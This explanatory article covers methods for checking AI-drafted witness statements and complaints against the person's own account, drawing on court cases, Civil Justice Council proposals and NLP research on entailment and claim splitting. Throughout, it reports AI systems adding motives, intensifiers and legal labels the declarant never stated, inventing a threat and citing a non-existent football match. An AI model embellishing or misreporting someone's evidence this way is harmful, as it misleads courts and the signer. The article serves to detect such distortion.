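# Detecting unsupported characterisation by comparing a person's account with the AI-drafted statement

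## What is compared, and why it matters in statements made for a court

People now use AI systems to turn what someone said about an event into a formal document, such as a witness statement for a trial, a victim's statement for a sentencing hearing, or a complaint to a court or a council. The system may add unsupported characterisation, which is wording that interprets or evaluates the events and has no source in what the person said. It can be a conclusion, a motive, a legal label or a single adverb. One way to find it is to compare the document with the record of the person's words and check where each assertion came from.

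The declarant is the person whose story the document tells and who will sign it. The account is what the declarant said or wrote about the events, excluding anybody's instructions on how to write them up. The draft is the document the AI system produced from the account.

### R v Gibson

An English criminal appeal of September 2026, *R v Jerome Gibson* (EWCA Crim 1302), is a clear example of the problem. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer uploaded the transcript of a victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot, a commercial AI assistant, and asked it for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". A victim personal statement tells the sentencing court what the crime has done to the victim. The officer wanted the statement to meet the higher harm category for sentencing, quoted the sentencing guideline in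 the prompt, and said the aim was to get the highest sentence and make a judge weep. Copilot's statement drew on the interview, but the Court of Appeal thought it read very much as an exercise in rhetoric or advocacy.

The sentencing judge had already recognised the problem with the statement and relied on only two details from it: that Gibson had worn a balaclava, and that the victim feared he intended to kill her. She had said both in interview. The Court of Appeal accepted that Copilot had not fabricated either detail, held that the statement had not increased the 44-month sentence, and rejected that ground of appeal. But it called the officer's use of AI "deplorable", and said that no police officer should ever write a witness statement this way and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case.

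The judge separated the statement into assertions, kept those the victim had made herself, and gave the rest no weight. An automatic check has to do the same. The distinctions can be fine, even with the two facts that the judge kept. The victim reported a fear. If a draft had said "he intended to kill me", it would have described his state of mind instead of hers, and her report would not have supported it, even though almost every word matches her account.

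Copilot received the officer's prompt along with the transcript, and any phrase about higher harm in the statement could have come from the prompt. A check that compares the draft with everything Copilot received will find such a phrase in the prompt and pass it, so the draft has to be compared with the person's account alone.

In Gibson's case the officer asked for the exaggeration, but a person who asks only for a tidy version may get some anyway. The Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* gives the hypothetical example of an employee who has an AI assistant turn notes about a failed software project into a polished account. Although the employee supplies all the facts, the assistant may choose which events to emphasise, strengthen the causal language or add inferences. Reading the draft for obvious errors would not show whether it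 had.

### The witness's own evidence

Witnesses in England and Wales do not have to type their own statements. Police officers write them from what witnesses tell them, and lawyers routinely help with the drafting. According to Dolan and Hill's summary, a statement must reflect the witness's own uninfluenced evidence, keep to a factual account, and contain no unauthorised opinion or advocacy. The witness must also have read the statement, or heard it read out, before signing it as true.

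In the civil courts, the rule is in practice directions, which supplement the Civil Procedure Rules. Under Practice Direction 32, a statement should be in the witness's own words if practicable. Practice Direction 57AC, which governs trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, goes further. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* quotes the passage that comes closest to specifying the check. A lawyer may take primary responsibility for drafting, but the content should be "taken from, and should not go beyond" the record or notes obtained from the witness.

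The courts enforced the ban on argument in witness statements well before AI was used to draft them. In *JD Wetherspoon plc v Harris* (2013), Mr Justice Briggs considered a witness statement full of argument, commentary and submission. He held that those parts were an abuse and should be struck out.

The rule's two instructions, "Do not go beyond the notes" and "Do not argue", need different tests. Comparing the statement with the notes can test the first, but testing the second means judging the sentence itself, whatever its source. If a witness says in interview that the other side's director is a crook, the comparison will pass the word "crook" because the witness used it, but a court may still want it removed.

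Human drafters also produce statements that don't match the witness's account. Law Gazette reported a study in which McLean compared tape recordings of 16 police interviews with witnesses to the resulting written statements. On average, the statements left out 14 pieces of information that the witness had given, with a range from 4 to 38. In four cases, the officer had written down a fact that directly contradicted what the witness said. The sample is small, but the method is the right one, and it was possible only because the tapes had been kept. McLean's count of omissions also matters because a statement can mislead by what it leaves out, which a search for additions will not reveal.

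### What the Civil Justice Council has proposed

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil justice system in England and Wales, addressed AI drafting in an interim report in February 2026. It proposed that lawyers declare, for trial witness statements, that AI had not generated the content, "including by way of altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing the witness's evidence". The declaration would not apply to transcription. Most other statements would not need it either, as the Council thought it enough to name the lawyer who took responsibility for them.

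The word "rephrasing" is awkward in that list because a faithful paraphrase adds nothing to the evidence, and a good comparison should not flag it. Under the February wording, though, no lawyer could have signed the declaration for a statement that contained one. The Council also thought that using AI to find a better way of expressing what the witness said would appear to go beyond what Practice Direction 57AC currently permits.

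The final report was published on 29 October 2026 and makes 15 recommendations, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026). The declaration now falls to the witness, who would state that AI used in preparing the statement "has not generated or influenced its substantive content". Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) reproduces the definitions, under which generating content means producing or modifying it, intentionally or not, and influencing it means affecting its selection, analysis, development or evaluation without producing any of it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) explains that the duty would apply to witnesses with or without a lawyer, except for statements that lawyers prepare and sign themselves for procedural or interim purposes. The recommendations are not in force, and the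 Civil Procedure Rule Committee has yet to consider them.

Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) quotes the working group as wanting attention on "the result of such use, not on the use itself". Comparing a person's account with the draft examines the result, so it partly fits this approach. However, it can't detect influence through selection, which leaves no unsupported words in the draft. If an assistant picks the five most damaging events out of twenty and reports each one faithfully, it has influenced the statement, but every sentence will pass the comparison. Lewis Silkin worries about the opposite error, that "influence" could catch sensible uses such as putting raw evidence into chronological order.

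A comparison that finds no unsupported claims is not enough to justify the proposed declaration. A claim with no source in the account is a reason to doubt the declaration, but the drafting history is needed to show whether the claim came from the AI system, the lawyer or a later conversation.

Without the person's account, there is nothing to compare the statement with. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* discusses *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), a High Court dispute between two brothers in which two defence witnesses had put their statements through ChatGPT for grammar, spelling and presentation. Both said they had first written their own drafts. The court saw neither draft, treated the evidence cautiously and gave the statements less weight. If ChatGPT had only corrected the spelling, the first drafts would have been the natural way to show it.

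The account also has to predate the draft. In *R v FGD* (2026), the Court of Appeal dealt with a rape trial that collapsed after the complainant admitted preparing for cross-examination with a chatbot. According to Eastern Eye's *How a UK rape trial sparked a warning over AI-generated testimony*, the judges warned that an honest witness who reads AI-generated responses could unintentionally change the emphasis of their evidence, or begin to believe that events happened differently. A declarant who has read a vivid draft may well face the same risk. Asking them afterwards whether the draft is right is a weaker safeguard than it looks, and an account recorded after they have read the draft is a poor basis for checking it.

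### Complaints

A complaint has more freedom. Its nearest equivalent in the civil courts is the statement of case, which sets out a party's claim or defence. The Civil Justice Council accepts that statements of case can and should contain legal submissions in many circumstances, and in its final report it asks for no AI declaration on them. They still carry a statement of truth, and the facts in them must still be the complainant's.

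A check on a complaint therefore has to separate argument from factual claims before it flags anything. A tenant's complaint may say "The landlord breached his duty to repair" even if the tenant never used those words, because that is argument. "The landlord knew about the fault in March" is a factual claim, so it needs a source.

AI-assisted complaints may also contain more unsupported material for the comparison to find. At the panel discussion reported by Mondaq, Matthew Hendra of the defence and technology company Thales described longer, more complex AI-assisted complaints that raise issues which would not have featured before. The same article cites a BBC report of complaints that once filled a single sheet of A4 and now run to 20 pages. Some of the added pages will be law and argument, but if the person's account is still one page long, any facts in the complaint that are missing from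 the account deserve suspicion.

### The parts of the check

An invented example will illustrate the remaining terms. A tenant gives this account: "The boiler stopped on the third. I rang the landlord twice that week and he never picked up. My son's had a cough since." The draft reads: "The boiler failed on the third of the month. The landlord deliberately ignored my repeated calls, and my son fell ill as a result."

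A claim is one assertion in the draft, small enough for a reader to judge it supported or not. The second sentence of the draft is too big to be one claim, because it asserts that the tenant rang more than once, that the landlord did not answer, that he meant not to answer, that the son fell ill, and that the illness was a result. The first two have a source in the tenant's account, but the landlord's intention does not. The causal claim has no source either, because the word "since" in the account gives only the order of events. Whoever runs the check has to choose a standard of support, and that standard determines whether a cough is enough for "fell ill".

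That standard is entailment, which means that one text gives sufficient ground for accepting another. "I rang twice" entails "I called repeatedly" on most readings, but "He never picked up" does not entail "he deliberately ignored me". A span is a continuous run of words in the draft or the account. The spans to mark in the tenant's draft are "deliberately" and "as a result". A strict reader would also mark "ignored", because it suggests intention and "did not answer" would not.

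The check first splits the draft into claims, then finds the passages of the account that bear on each claim, a step called alignment. A verifier then tests whether the account entails each claim. The verifier is a model that takes an account and a claim and returns a judgement or score of support. If the account does not entail a claim, the check marks the span that has no source and shows it beside the nearest passage of the account. A person compares the two and decides what to do.

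The check raises a false alarm if it flags "repeated calls", which the person's account supports, and it misses an unsupported claim if it passes "deliberately". The false-alarm rate is the share of supported claims that the check flags, and the catch rate is the share of unsupported claims that it flags.

Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, 4 of them unsupported, and the check flags 3 of those 4 along with 6 of the 36 supported ones. Its catch rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is about 17%, but two-thirds of its flags are mistaken. Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because a check that never flagged anything would be right about 36 of the 40 claims, or 90%, while catching none of the unsupported ones. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims passed and the share of unsupported claims flagged. The check that flags nothing scores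 50% on this measure, and the working one scores about 79%.

When a check misses an unsupported characterisation, the declarant signs somebody else's inference as their own evidence. False alarms take up the reviewer's time, and a reviewer who has dismissed twenty of them will probably read the next flag less carefully. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, points out that checking every significant claim against the original evidence uses up some of the time that AI saved, but thinks this may be necessary in criminal justice. An automatic check can reduce the checking time only if most of its flags are worth reading.

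### Unsupported and false

A flag means that the account does not support the claim, not that the claim is false. The landlord may have watched the phone ring and chosen not to answer, and a message he sent to a friend that evening might prove it. "Deliberately" would then be true, but it would still have no source in what the tenant said. That is reason enough to remove it from a witness statement, because the witness's duty, as Dolan and Hill put it, is to give a truthful account of facts within their own knowledge. The landlord's message can go before the court as separate evidence.

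A statement can also be false even though the account supports it. If the boiler stopped on the fourth but the tenant misremembers the date, and the draft repeats the tenant's date, the check correctly passes it. Finding that error takes other evidence, perhaps an engineer's log. Some of the best-known AI failures also need outside evidence to detect. Thorne recounts how West Midlands Police used Copilot's reference to disorder at a football match that had never taken place. No declarant had given an account to compare with it, so the way to catch the error was to look up the fixture.

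The distinction determines what the reviewer should do with a flag. The reviewer can always delete the flagged span. If the point matters, the reviewer can ask the declarant about it, but "did he ignore you deliberately?" suggests the answer, and Practice Direction 57AC aims to keep leading questions of that sort out of the preparation of a statement. "What do you know about why he didn't answer?" leaves the declarant free to say "nothing". The reviewer should date the reply and record it separately from the first account, so that a later reader can tell what the declarant said unprompted from what they said only after the AI draft had suggested it.

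## Deciding what counts as supported by the account

Before a check can flag anything, whoever runs it has to decide which texts may support a claim and how strong the support must be. In this invented example, an employee gives the following account:

> "I emailed my manager, Dana, on 3 March and asked for Friday off. She didn't reply. On 6 March she put me on the late shift. I'd told her in February that I pick my son up at five. I think two others got moved as well. I was upset."

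An AI system turns it into this draft:

> "(1) On 3 March I asked my manager, Dana, by email for leave on the Friday. (2) She deliberately ignored my request. (3) Three days later, in retaliation, she moved me to the late shift, although she knew that I collect my son at five. (4) I was left severely distressed by this discriminatory treatment."

Nearly everyone would accept sentence 1 and object to something in sentence 4. Readers will disagree about "she knew", because the employee said only that they had told Dana.

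### Which words count as evidence

An instruction cannot support a claim, just as the police officer's prompt in *R v Gibson* could not. If the employee had added "make it strong", those words could not have justified the word "severely".

People often mix facts and instructions in one message. In "make it strong, she's done this to me twice before", the first three words are an instruction and the rest belongs to the account. "Say she did it on purpose" is harder to classify because it is an instruction that may also express the employee's belief. The safest course is to treat it as an instruction and ask the employee what they know about Dana's reasons. If they answer "I think she did it on purpose", the account supports "I believe she did it on purpose" but not "she did it on purpose".

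If the account is an interview, the source has to include the interviewer's questions, since a short answer means little without them. "Did she know about your son?" followed by "Yes" supports "She knew about my son", but the question alone supports nothing. Even a "yes" can mislead, because someone who says "yeah" throughout a conversation may only be showing that they are listening. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asked whether Axon's Draft One, which writes police reports from the audio of officers' body-worn cameras, would write this up as agreement or a confession.

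Outside material can also enter a draft through forms. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest before the system writes anything. In Axon's own records software, the system also uses whatever the officer has already entered in the rest of the report. If the draft calls an incident violent, the word may have come from the form, so it should be checked against what people actually said.

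### Keeping the account and the first draft

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test, reported by Australia's ABC News in October 2026, of Draft One on a past case. The draft stated that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the camera footage, the woman said on it that there had been no threats. The officer could correct the draft because the footage still existed.

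To find out who introduced an error, a reviewer needs the first draft as well. When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025, it found that the system kept neither the first draft nor any later version. The officer copied the text into the police report, and the draft disappeared when the window closed. An Axon product manager had told a panel that the company did not store the original draft "by design", because it did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. If a report said that a suspect "made a threatening gesture", a reviewer could not tell from the records whether the officer had seen the gesture or the system had inferred it from the audio.

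California has since regulated AI-drafted police reports through SB 524, enacted on 10 October 2025 (CalMatters, *SB 524*, 2025) and now in section 13663 of the California Penal Code. For as long as a police agency keeps an official report written with AI, it must also keep the first draft and an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage used for the report. The first draft is the initial text that AI alone produced. The officer signs the report to verify that the facts are true, and no draft other than the official report counts as the officer's statement.

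A comparison also needs a record of what the officer told the system. The law covers systems that work from an officer's dictation, but it doesn't require the agency to keep the dictation. Axon has added an option to retain the original draft, which is off by default according to its May 2026 guide. The system doesn't save the officer's later edits, or what the officer narrates or types before the draft appears, although it logs that the officer provided something. A California department that turns the option on will therefore have the first draft and the signed report, and the footage if it keeps that too. If the report mentions a smell of alcohol that nobody spoke of on camera, the detail could have come from the officer's typed notes or from the system, and the department can't check because the notes weren't saved.

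A missing account can directly affect a case. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* describes a drink-driving arrest in Arizona on 29 October 2026. The trooper's narrative ended with a notice that an AI tool, Truleo, had helped write it and that all the facts came from the officer's account. Commissioner Daniel Fenzel noted that the court did not have the original account. He could not tell how much of the narrative AI had written, so he held that he could not determine probable cause and released the suspect, who was later charged.

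ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* covers a later case, in which the arrest narrative came from Draft One. Fenzel found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information about what the AI had contributed. The police force involved knew of no other commissioner in the county making such findings, so this may be his practice alone. Still, his reasoning in the drink-driving case seems right. According to the notice, every fact came from the officer's account, but nobody could check that without the account.

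Anyone setting up a check should keep the recording or the declarant's own text, the questions, the instructions to the system, the first draft, and every later version with the name of whoever changed it. The instructions should go in a separate file from the account.

### A ladder of support

An account can support a claim more or less closely. The table runs from the closest support to none, with examples of claims that could appear in a draft based on the employee's account.

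| Degree of support | Wording in a draft | Relation to the account |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | "I was upset." | The employee's exact words |
| Paraphrase | "Dana did not answer." | Means the same as "She didn't reply" |
| Merging of passages | "I emailed Dana on 3 March to ask for Friday off, but she did not reply." | Joins two sentences |
| Arithmetic | "Dana put me on the late shift three days after my email." | Counts from 3 March to 6 March |
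| Strict deduction | "I had told Dana when I pick up my son before she put me on the late shift." | February comes before March |
| Inference most readers would draw | "Dana knew that I pick my son up at five." | People usually remember what someone tells them, but not always |
| Plausible guess | "Dana moved me because I had asked for Friday off." | The timing fits, but so would other reasons |
| No basis | "I have not slept properly since." | Nothing in the account bears on it |

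A draft can use the employee's exact words and still say more than the account supports. If it copied "two others got moved as well" but left out "I think", it would turn a tentative belief into a fact. Calculated details can also depend on how the account is read. "Three days later" is right if Dana made the change on 6 March, which is the natural reading, but the employee could have meant that the late shift itself fell on that day.

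### Where published definitions draw the line

In formal logic, a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation where the text is true. "Dana knew" fails this test because Dana might have forgotten the conversation or never taken it in. Many inferences that nobody would question in ordinary life also fail it.

Language-processing researchers adopted a looser standard. In 2005 Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised a competition in which programs had to judge whether one short text could be inferred from another. They instructed annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain (PASCAL, *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop*, 2005). When a news text mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, the annotators accepted that he died in 1993, although in theory he could have died of his wounds the following year.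 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, quote a later version of the definition, under which a claim can be inferred if a human reader with common background knowledge would typically infer that it is "most likely true".

"Dana knew" meets that standard, and so do some claims that a court might want to examine. In one of the competition's examples, "Guerrillas killed a civilian" follows from a report that they killed a peasant, but in a war crimes case, whether the victim was a civilian could be the point in dispute. The guidelines also ignored differences of tense, but in a statement it can be crucial whether a driver had been drinking before a crash or was drinking after it. A verifier trained on labels like these will tend to pass the same kinds of claims.

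*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets a stricter test, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), for text that an AI system writes from a source. A sentence *s* is attributable to source passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*". It is accurate to say "According to the employee, Dana didn't reply", but not "According to the employee, Dana deliberately ignored the request".

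The phrase "with a chosen level of confidence" does not specify how strict to be, but annotators had strict instructions to assume nothing beyond what the text conveyed, and to reject a sentence that was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even slight details. AIS does allow arithmetic. Rashkin and colleagues add the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. They point out that even this sum requires the reader to know which films make up the trilogy, and to assume that all three times are for the theatrical editions.

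Under AIS, annotators also judge a sentence by what it means in context. If someone asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old", the annotator judges the claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The same method helps with reading an account. "I was upset" at the end of an employee's story means upset about what had just happened, so writing in the draft that the treatment upset the employee doesn't add a new cause.

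Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, argue against treating support as a yes-or-no question. They propose that the system report what kind of support a statement has, such as quotation, paraphrase, deduction, deduction that depends on assumptions, or induction, which goes beyond what the evidence strictly establishes. In one of their examples, a company's report gives a figure for "total revenue" and a chatbot presents it as "revenue". The answer assumes that the two terms mean the same thing to the person asking, even though it looks fully supported.

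Their taxonomy is a proposal, and they have not yet tested whether annotators can tell the categories apart. They also warn that almost any inference can seem to need an unstated premise, so the categories could multiply. Still, the idea fits "Dana knew" well, because this deduction assumes that Dana took in and remembered what the employee told her. If the check writes that assumption next to the flag, the reviewer can see what they have to decide.

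### Why a signed statement needs a stricter line

An inference that is very probably right is usually good enough for a news summary, whose reader mostly wants the gist, but a declarant vouches for each sentence from their own knowledge and may have to defend it under questioning. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports a talk to police chiefs by Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association. He told them that "the software does not testify" and warned that AI should not introduce explanations, observations or conclusions that the officer cannot personally support.

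A court also has to draw its own inferences. If the statement says "She knew" instead of "I told her in February", the judge can't consider how long before the shift change the conversation took place or whether Dana was likely to remember it. The declarant loses nothing by stating the fact instead of the inference, since the judge can still conclude that Dana knew. A declarant is also usually available to answer questions, whereas the writer of a news summary often can't question the source.

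For a signed statement, a claim should count as supported only if the account states it or it follows by strict deduction. The draft may quote, paraphrase, merge, count and deduce, but the check should flag any claim that goes further, even if most readers would agree with it. Allowing only the declarant's exact words would wrongly flag every harmless rewording.

Even strict deduction needs some background knowledge, such as the fact that February comes before March. A workable rule allows the ordinary meanings of words, the calendar and simple arithmetic, but not assumptions about what a particular person knew, wanted or felt. A complaint can still include an inference about what Dana knew as part of its argument, provided the draft presents it as an inference.

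### When readers disagree

Even with a clear standard, people will label some claims differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested how much of this disagreement is carelessness. They showed each of about 500 pairs of sentences to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely one sentence was to be true given the other. If people disagreed only through error around one right answer, the ratings for a pair should cluster around a single point. They did for most pairs, but 20% of the pairs had a substantial second cluster, and the pattern held up on ratings that the researchers had set aside for testing.

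Some of the words people disagreed about could easily appear in a statement. They differed on whether swatting something is always forceful, and on how strongly "confess that" implies that what follows is true. If a declarant says "he confessed that he'd taken the money", some readers will accept "he took the money" as supported, while others will accept only that he confessed.

In a separate experiment, people's ratings varied more when they saw more context. The variance was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences, and 0.56 for a full paragraph. Longer texts are also more tiring to judge, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as exploratory, but it is a reason to doubt that a longer interview will settle a contested label by itself.

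Contested claims can distort a test of the check. In the earlier example, the check caught three of four unsupported claims, or 75%. If a labeller had also marked four contested claims as unsupported, and the check had passed all four, its catch rate would have been about 38% with no change to the check. The 20% figure is not an estimate for real statements, because it comes from pairs the researchers picked to balance the labels, but a few contested claims are enough to cause this problem.

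Better instructions can reduce disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept theirs light because they wanted to know what people infer without guidance. Rashkin and colleagues trained their annotators, gave them detailed guidelines and reached moderate to high agreement. Language researchers have long disagreed about which approach is better. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount that Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise limits on the use of world knowledge, while Manning thought annotation should be natural for untrained people. For signed statements, the precise approach is better because the aim is to apply a rule of evidence consistently.

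Instructions won't remove all disagreement between annotators, however. Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, identified ten sources of disagreement. Some came from annotators' biases or the design of the task, but others came from uncertainty in what the sentences meant. They tried handling such cases with either a separate "Complicated" label or several labels at once, and found that allowing several labels recovered more of the possible interpretations.

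Anyone building a test set for the check should have several people label each claim and keep their individual votes. Claims that careful readers disagree on can go into a borderline group, which is reported separately and left out of the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. A verifier's score doesn't reliably identify these claims. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski compared human ratings with the probabilities from BERT, a language model of the time, BERT sometimes gave one label a high probability when people were split, or spread its probability across several labels when they agreed.

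How to treat a borderline claim depends on what the check is for. In *X-PARADE* (2023), a dataset that compares paragraphs across languages, annotators marked words as the same, inferable or new. When they disagreed, a word could count as inferable if any one of them had found a way to infer it, because the others might have missed it. A signed statement needs the opposite rule, so the reviewer should see any claim that even one careful reader cannot infer from the account without an extra assumption.

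### The employee's draft, labelled

It helps to label unsupported wording by category as well, because the right correction depends on the category:

- A **conclusion** states what the facts are supposed to show, such as a cause or what someone else knew. The reviewer can replace it with the facts.
- A **motive** gives a person's reason or intention. It has to go unless the declarant can say how they know it, for example because the person told them.
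- A **legal label** applies a term that the law defines. It may belong in a complaint, as argument, but not in a witness statement.
- An **intensifier** raises the degree of something without adding a fact, and the reviewer can usually just delete it.
- An **evaluative word** praises or blames, as "callous" would if the draft used it of Dana. The reviewer can usually delete this too, or replace it with what the person did.

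Some words fit two categories. "Discriminatory" both blames Dana and names a legal wrong. The table lists it as a legal label because alleging a legal wrong is more serious than adding blame.

| Claim in the draft | Closest passage of the account | Degree of support | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I emailed Dana on 3 March to ask for leave on the Friday | "I emailed my manager, Dana, on 3 March and asked for Friday off" | Paraphrase | Supported |
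| 2a. Dana did not respond | "She didn't reply" | Paraphrase | Supported |
| 2b. Dana chose not to respond | "She didn't reply" | Plausible guess | Unsupported: motive |
| 3a. Three days later Dana moved me to the late shift | "On 6 March she put me on the late shift" | Arithmetic | Supported |
| 3b. Dana did so in retaliation | None | Plausible guess | Unsupported: motive |
| 3c. I collect my son at five | "I pick my son up at five" | Paraphrase | Supported |
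| 3d. Dana knew this when she moved me | "I'd told her in February" | Inference most readers would draw | Borderline: conclusion |
| 4a. The treatment distressed me | "I was upset" | Paraphrase | Supported |
| 4b. The distress was severe | "I was upset" | No basis | Unsupported: intensifier |
| 4c. The treatment was discriminatory | None | No basis | Unsupported: legal label |

Five claims are supported, four are unsupported and one is borderline. The unsupported words are "deliberately ignored", "in retaliation", "severely" and "discriminatory". "Ignored" is included because it suggests that Dana saw the email, which the employee never said. "Distressed" is slightly stronger than the employee's word, "upset". It is acceptable here as a paraphrase, but a cautious reviewer could restore the original.

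One approach to "she knew" is to write out its possible readings and test each one, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes for ambiguous text. The phrase could mean that Dana had received the information at some point, or that she had it in mind when she changed the shift. The employee's account supports only the first reading. The draft suggests the second, because "although she knew" implies that she went ahead regardless. Under the standard recommended for signed statements, the check should flag the phrase, and the reviewer can replace it with "although I had told her in February". In a test set, the phrase stays in the borderline group because reasonable readers will disagree about it.

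The draft also leaves out "I think two others got moved as well". If Dana moved three people, retaliation against one of them becomes a less likely explanation, so the omission changes the meaning of the account. None of the ten labels records the omission, so a reviewer has to check each sentence of the account against the draft to find it.

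## Splitting the draft into claims and matching them to the account

A person found the ten claims in the employee's draft by reading it carefully. An automatic check needs a splitter, a program that turns the draft into a list of claims. Most recent splitters are language models following a written prompt. The verifier receives only that list, so it cannot check any words the splitter leaves out.

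### From sentences to claims

The simplest splitter cuts the draft at full stops. It loses no words, and each flag points to a sentence the reviewer can find. But a sentence can contain several claims, as sentence 3 of the employee's draft does: "Three days later, in retaliation, she moved me to the late shift, although she knew that I collect my son at five." The account clearly supports only two of these four claims, so any single verdict on the whole sentence will be wrong about part of it.

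FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023 to score AI-written biographies, popularised a smaller unit called the atomic fact, a short statement that carries one piece of information. A language model breaks the biography into atomic facts, and the score is the share of them that a source such as Wikipedia supports. *VERISCORE* (2024) criticises FActScore's splitter for leaving pronouns unresolved, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and for extracting everything instead of only verifiable claims. Extracting everything is useful here, because this check is meant to find opinions and interpretations.

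Nobody has settled how small an atomic fact should be. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) cites a comparison in which different splitters produced averages of between 20 and 33 claims per biography. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) shows that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could in principle be split into claims as small as "California exists". For a signed statement, a sensible rule is to split wherever the account could support one part and not the other, and nowhere else.

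Small claims also lose their context. If an account mentions two managers, the claim "He shouted at me" may match a passage about the wrong manager. Gunjal and Durrett therefore propose "molecular facts", which carry enough context to stand alone and as little extra information as possible. They tested the idea on biographies of people who share a name, such as a swimmer and a footballer both called Dick Hanley. The verifier correctly judged 22% of the unsupported claims when given atomic facts, and 39% when given molecular ones.

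Added context can also do harm by bringing a second fact into the claim. Gunjal and Durrett found this problem in 1.7% of claims with a cautious rewriting prompt and 9.6% with a simpler one. Suppose a splitter rewrites "She moved me to the late shift" as "Dana, who knew about my son, moved me to the late shift". If the verifier rejects that claim, the reviewer can't tell whether the problem is the shift or what Dana knew. A splitter for statements should replace "she" with "Dana" and add nothing else.

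Metropolitansky and Larson's own splitter, Claimify, handles context more carefully than most. It works through the text one sentence at a time, with up to five sentences on either side as context:

1. In the selection stage, a language model decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable and removes the parts that are not.
2. In the disambiguation stage, it looks for wording with more than one reading and uses the context to choose between them. If readers would probably not agree on the reading, Claimify discards the whole sentence.
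3. In the decomposition stage, it splits what remains into claims that stand alone, and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

The brackets would suit a check on statements because a reviewer could immediately see what the splitter had added, but the first two stages would be unsuitable.

### How a splitter can remove the evidence

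Sentence 2 of the employee's draft is "She deliberately ignored my request". Suppose the splitter turns it into "Dana did not respond to my request". The verifier finds "She didn't reply" in the account and passes the claim. The check then marks the sentence as supported, although "deliberately" is still in the draft the declarant is about to sign.

Claimify's selection stage deliberately makes this kind of deletion. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, it removes "mind blowing" from a sentence about a neutron star spinning at "mind blowing speeds", but keeps the figure of up to 600 rotations per second. In another, it keeps the styles of Islamic calligraphy but removes the remark that they reflect "the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization". Their guidelines for human annotators also treat "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as an interpretation,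 not a factual claim. This makes sense for fact-checking, since no search can settle whether a speed is mind blowing. In a witness statement, the same rule would discard "severely" and probably "discriminatory" before anyone had compared them with the account.

Their experiments give an idea of how often this happens. They ran four splitters on answers from Microsoft Copilot, divided each sentence into elements, and recorded which elements the resulting claims covered. They counted it as an error when a splitter explicitly kept an unverifiable element. For a check on characterisation, the error is to drop one, so the third column of this table should be read in the opposite way to theirs:

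| Splitter | Verifiable elements kept | Unverifiable elements explicitly kept | Claims that follow from the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 11.2% | 99.0% |
| VeriScore | 56.1% | 3.1% | 99.2% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 73.8% | 96.6% |
| DnD | 92.2% | 80.5% | 89.1% |

Claimify had the best overall score in the study but explicitly kept only about one in nine unverifiable elements. SAFE, which builds on FActScore's prompt, kept about three-quarters. DnD, which splits the text and adds context in a single prompt, kept slightly more, but roughly one in nine of its claims did not follow from the original text, so using it would sometimes mean attributing the splitter's own words to the draft. Of the four, SAFE looks like the best starting point. The relevance check in its full version should be switched off, since *VERISCORE* reports that it unexpectedly removes verifiable claims.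 The "unverifiable" elements in these answers included advice and speculation as well as characterisation, so the rates for statements could differ.

A better solution is to forbid rewording. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, instruct their splitter to reproduce claims verbatim, so that the verifier tests what the text asserts and not a silently corrected paraphrase. The model may not always follow this instruction, but a simple program can list every word of the draft that appears in none of the claims. Most will be connecting words such as "and", but a missing "deliberately" will be easy to spot. Metropolitansky and Larson's test of coverage could check for missing meaning, provided that unverifiable elements count as content the splitter must keep.

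Splitters rarely make gross errors. In *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, people inspected 120 randomly chosen segments and the claims split from them. They found problems in 11 (9%), but no omissions or invented content, and correcting the problems barely changed the overall scores. However, five of the 11 were slight shifts in meaning, and even a slight shift can hide a motive, as when "ignored" becomes "did not answer".

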